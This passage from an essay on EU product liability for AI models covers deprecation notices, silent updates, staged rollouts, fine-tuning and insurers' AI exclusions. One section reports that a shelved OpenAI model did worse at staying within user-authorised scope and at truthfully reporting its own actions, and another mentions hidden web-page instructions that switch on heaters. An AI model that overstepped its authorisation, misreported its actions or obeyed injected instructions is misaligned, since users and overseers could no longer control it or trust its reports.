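A fixed version is available only until the provider withdraws it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before requests to an old model fail. It told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. An earlier version of *Model Deprecations* gave six months' notice, subject to a footnote. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, also promised at least 60 days' notice, and said models would remain available for at least 365 days from launch.

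| Provider | Minimum notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days |
| Google | Two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft (2025) | 60 days |

OpenAI does not always seem to keep to its own notice periods. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for what look like ordinary models. It lists no reason alongside the dates. The replacement it recommends can also change while customers are preparing to move. OpenAI first told users of GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026, to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, and later to GPT-6.1 Sol. An app maker that began testing early may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends.

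### What customers are not told

These policies mostly cover the withdrawal of models. They do not commit providers to telling customers when they keep a model's name but change a filter, their own system instructions or the computers that run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates, which implies that other models may receive some, but neither definition specifies what an update may contain.

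Providers also publish change notes. In October 2026, OpenAI told developers that apps using its voice model could now act while the user was still speaking. Such a note helps developers use a new feature, but it doesn't tell them whether the model has become worse at telling questions from orders. For that, they would need the provider's test results for both versions, or have to run the tests themselves. OpenAI advises customers switching models to send typical requests to both and compare the answers. It scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026 and refers customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

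Customers who buy access through another company may be told even less. Anthropic emails customers on its own service about the retirement of models they use, but tells those on cloud platforms not to rely on getting an email. Amazon sets its own retirement dates, as does Google for the Claude models it manages.

Liability gives providers a reason to warn app makers before updating a model. Notice does not reduce what a provider owes injured people, but it can affect how a court divides the cost between the companies. Suppose the provider would bear 80 per cent of a loss after a silent update, but only 60 per cent if it had given the app maker two weeks' notice and early access to the new version. On a loss of 300,000 euros, notice would save the provider 60,000 euros if the app maker can pay its larger share.

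Liability also gives providers a reason to say less in their update notes. A note that the previous version "sometimes switched on appliances without a request" would be useful evidence for anyone who had a fire before the update, while "general improvements" would not. A vague note may keep a family from suspecting a fault the provider knows about, though if the family sues, a court can order the provider to disclose its internal test results.

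### Testing, staged releases and old versions

A provider that remains liable for its updates should test them more carefully and release them gradually. Suppose a hosted model runs assistants in one million homes, and an update introduces a fault that causes one fire a day for every 100,000 homes. If the provider updates every home at once and takes four days to notice the fault and restore the old version, it can expect 40 fires and 12 million euros of harm. If it starts with 1 per cent of homes, it can expect 0.4 fires and 120,000 euros of harm over the same four days.

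The small trial is much cheaper but less likely to reveal the fault. With 0.4 expected fires, the chance of seeing none in four days is about 67 per cent (e⁻⁰·⁴), so a provider that watches only for fires would usually update the other 990,000 homes. To catch the fault, it has to look for something more frequent, such as commands to heat a room that nobody asked to heat. The provider sees the commands, while the app maker is more likely to know what the resident wanted, so a staged release works best when the two companies share data.

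A provider that expects to pay for each extra day a faulty update stays in use has good reason to keep the previous version available. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, and could do so only because it still had that version ready to run.

Liability can give providers a reason to retire versions that are several years old. Suppose an old version brings in one million euros a month from 500 app makers and costs 900,000 euros a month to run. Without liability, the provider earns 100,000 euros a month and keeps the version available. If newly discovered flaws add 150,000 euros a month in expected compensation, the provider loses 50,000 euros a month and will want to retire it.

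Retiring a model can reduce safety, because all 500 app makers then have to move to one that behaves differently. If one move in a hundred introduces a dangerous fault, five assistants become dangerous. The provider would be liable for defects in the new model, but could often blame the app maker's design if instructions written for the old model failed with the new one. The provider therefore avoids the whole cost of the old model's flaws but bears only part of the cost of the move. App makers may also lose features. Anthropic's recent models, for instance, no longer accept the settings that let developers control how random the answers were, and the company suggests using written instructions instead.

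Providers have gentler options than withdrawing a model from everyone at once. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, and said it would keep serving them until further notice. This spares existing users a forced move and stops new products from depending on an old model. OpenAI may let some customers buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The provider would still control such a model and be liable for it, but could include the compensation it expects to pay in the price.

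Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than continuing to run the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for users and researchers who lose access to a model they value, not for lawsuits, but the commitment could help a family that needs an expert to test the version that was running on the night of a fire. The expert would also need the instructions and filters in use that night, which the commitment does not cover.

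### Giving up control

A provider remains liable for longer if it keeps control of a model, so it can shorten its liability by publishing the weights and no longer hosting the model. If a new test reveals a flaw a year after release and the flaw later causes a fire, a provider that still hosts the model can hardly argue that the flaw was undiscoverable. A provider that only published the weights probably still can, because its control ended at publication. The danger is greater in the second case, because the provider can no longer correct the copies in people's homes, yet its liability is lower.

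Few providers are likely to publish their best models just to reduce their liability. A company that earns 50 million euros a year from hosting a model will not give that up to avoid two million in compensation. Providers have more reason to publish an old model that earns little, because doing so pleases developers and ends the provider's duty to keep up with new research on the model's flaws. But publication does not excuse faults the model already had, licence disclaimers have no effect against an injured person, and the open-source exemption covers few commercial providers.

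A provider can also leave the EU market. Under Article 11(1)(a) of the Directive, a manufacturer owes nothing if it proves it never released the product in the EU. If a provider's licence excluded European companies and the small company in the fine-tuning case downloaded the weights anyway, the provider could use this defence. The small company would still owe the guest 300,000 euros, and no other company would share the cost.

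In 2024 Meta did not license its Llama models that process images to companies based in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The dispute at the time was mainly about using personal data to train models. Meta's decision shows that a provider can exclude the EU by licence, but it is not evidence that product liability would lead one to do so.

### How modifiers may respond

The small company in the fine-tuning case gains nothing legally by keeping its changes small, because it sells the assistant under its own name. Its best protection is to run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 1,000 casual remarks before the sale and keep the results. If the original model also makes the mistake, the results support a claim for recourse against the provider. If only the fine-tuned model makes it, the company finds out before anyone is hurt.

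A company that works on other people's products has a reason to avoid changing them. Suppose a repair service could fine-tune the model in a used assistant to reduce the share of remarks it mistakes for orders from 30 in 1,000 to 5. The same training might make the assistant slower to obey "off". The service could count as the manufacturer if it resold the altered assistant and a court found that the change had created a new danger, but it would not if it resold the assistant unchanged. The defence for unaffected parts limits the risk, and the Directive's preamble protects ordinary repairs, but the service cannot be sure beforehand whether a court will treat the change as an ordinary repair, so it may leave a known fault unfixed.

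Providers that sell fine-tuning as a service almost certainly consent to the changes, so they cannot argue that a defect arose outside their control. To reduce their risk, they can screen training examples, forbid certain uses or stop offering the service. Williams and colleagues warn that requiring providers to prevent dangerous modifications could make them so restrictive that they hold back innovation. Liability could have the same effect.

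OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new versions. Their existing versions will run until OpenAI withdraws the underlying model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini will stop running on 14 January 2027, eight days after training on the service ends.

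The last stage of the closure comes four weeks after the Directive starts to apply, which is weak evidence that the two are connected. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, the closure is not limited to Europe, and it began seven months before the Directive's starting date. Low demand or the cost of the service could explain it equally well. Whatever the cause, some customers will probably switch to open-weight models. No provider screens the training examples for those models or can switch off a dangerous version, so modification becomes harder to supervise.

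### Economic studies of liability and patches

Economists studied similar trade-offs when software companies began correcting security flaws after release. In *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay modelled when a monopolist selling flawed software would make it more secure, either because it was liable for customers' losses or because it could release patches, which are corrections that customers install. They found that patches can improve security and benefit society whatever kind of loss customers face, as long as the patches are cheap to install or cheap to develop. Whether liability does the same depends largely on how much losses differ between customers.

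Price theory suggests why such differences matter. Suppose each customer has a one in 1,000 chance of losing 300,000 euros through a flaw, an expected loss of 300 euros. Customers who know this will pay 300 euros less for the software, so the vendor bears the cost and has a reason to remove the flaw. If the vendor had to compensate them, it could charge 300 euros more and would be no worse off. Prices give the vendor a weaker incentive when one customer uses a model to write poems and another uses it to run heaters, or when customers misjudge the danger, a case the study also examined. They give it no incentive to protect a guest, who buys nothing. The study's model concerns customers' losses, so it probably understates how much liability can help other people.

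Customers of a hosted model don't have to install patches, but an app maker that builds on one should retest its assistant after every update, which can cost more than installing a patch.

*Security Patch Management* models a vendor that releases patches on one schedule and a firm that applies them on another. In this model, making the vendor liable cannot by itself produce the best result for society unless the two schedules already match, but having the vendor share the firm's costs can. Suppose a provider releases a safer version every month, and an app maker can afford to test one version every three months. The app maker will run versions with known faults for much of the year, and making the provider liable does not give the app maker more money for tests. Free test requests or a ready-made set of household questions might let it test more often. The comparison is imperfect because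 the Directive also makes the app maker liable, which gives it a reason of its own to test sooner.

August and Tunca (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of Liability Policies in Network Environments*, considered attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor can release a patch. A web page with hidden instructions that turn on heaters would be such an attack if the provider had no correction yet. In a related paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, they compare making the vendor pay part of the users' losses with making it pay part of the cost of patching. The best share of patching costs depends on how likely such attacks are and how much damage they could do. They also distinguish the short run, when the software's security is already set, from the long run, when liability can influence how the vendor designs it. Similarly, the Directive will probably affect contracts,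 notices and withdrawal dates first, and how providers train and test models only later.

These studies use mathematical models of security flaws, and none measures what companies did after a change in the law. They are more useful for identifying which costs matter than for predicting how the Directive will affect AI.

### Insurers' exclusions

Many small companies can bear strict liability only if they can insure against it. Insurers in the United States have begun to exclude AI claims. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced exclusions for generative AI, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes as optional. According to Insurance Journal (2026), one removes cover for injury and property damage from general liability policies, another does the same for the part that covers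 products, and a third applies only to harms such as those from advertising.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the forms' definition of generative AI, which covers trained systems able to create "content or responses". A home assistant built on a language model clearly fits. If the small company's policy contained either of the first two exclusions, its insurer could refuse to pay for the heater fire, and the guest could claim only against the company's own 40,000 euros.

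Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers use them. Alana McMullin, an American insurance lawyer, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms and expected rapid adoption. She also thought that some insurers might cover AI risks for an extra premium, because broad exclusions make a policy hard to sell. Older policies may cover AI accidents because they do not mention them. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are adding explicit terms on AI, which more often exclude cover than grant it. In 2025 the insurer Berkley wrote a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion, but for other policies, including those that cover professional mistakes and company directors.

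Insurers have little experience on which to base prices for AI liability cover. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. But much of the total came from patent, copyright and privacy disputes, which are of almost no use for estimating how often AI products cause physical damage such as house fires.

Insuring app makers is harder when they all use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 app makers, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a 300,000-euro claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, or 3 million euros, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the apps run on one hosted model and only a faulty update can cause an accident, there may instead be a 1 per cent chance a year of 1,000 claims, or 300 million euros. The average cost is still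 3 million euros, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer. An insurer might therefore accept app makers that use fixed model versions and refuse those that use a "latest" name, which switches to each new version automatically. That would reduce the danger from silent updates but delay useful corrections.

Insurance exclusions could also drive careful companies out of the market. A careful company with 5 million euros in assets may remove the heater function if insurance doesn't cover it, while a careless one with 40,000 euros may keep it because it has little to lose.

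The forms apply to American policies, so they are only an indirect guide to Europe. The Insurer (2024), a trade publication, points out that the Directive covers more products, more companies and more kinds of damage than the old rules, and adds duties to disclose evidence. Insurers therefore have reasons to raise prices or narrow their cover in Europe too, but this does not show that they have.

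### Separating liability from other causes

OpenAI cited safety, not liability, in the best-known recent decision to hold back a model. It confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

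Both faults would matter in a liability claim. An assistant may turn on a heater without its user's permission, and one that misreports its actions makes the cause of a fire harder to find. OpenAI also faced dozens of American lawsuits at the time, and its managers presumably had them in mind. But the new Directive is unlikely to explain the delay. A model released in October 2026 would probably have stayed under the 1985 rules, at least until a substantial update, so a company worried mainly about the Directive would have had a reason to release it before 9 December.

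Companies give reasons other than liability for withdrawing old models. Anthropic says it retires them to free computing capacity for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5. OpenAI has cited declining use and a wish to simplify its range. These statements do not rule out liability as a motive, since companies have little to gain from announcing that they fear lawsuits. But given these other explanations, a shorter notice period, such as Anthropic's 60 days, is poor evidence that liability influenced the decision.

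Changes that follow a ruling would be stronger evidence that liability affects how providers release and update models, particularly if a provider treated European customers differently from others. For example, it might withdraw an old version in the EU first, or require confirmation before heating there but not elsewhere. The AI Act could also explain such changes, because its duties for high-risk systems start while the first claims under the Directive are in the courts.

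### The evaluation due by December 2030

Article 20 of the Directive requires the European Commission to report on some of these effects by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. The reports must cover the costs and benefits of the national laws, a comparison with other countries in the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), and the availability of product liability insurance. The Commission may also examine how companies test, announce or withdraw software, but it doesn't have to.

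Under Article 19, member states must also publish final judgments of their appeal and highest courts in cases under the Directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The database will not include claims that companies settle or cases that end in a lower court. A family whose house burns in the summer of 2027 may sue in 2028, win in 2030 and face an appeal until 2032, so the first report may contain few judgments about AI. Insurers renew many policies every year, so the Commission could learn much sooner from their prices and exclusions whether small app makers can still afford to sell a product that controls a heater.
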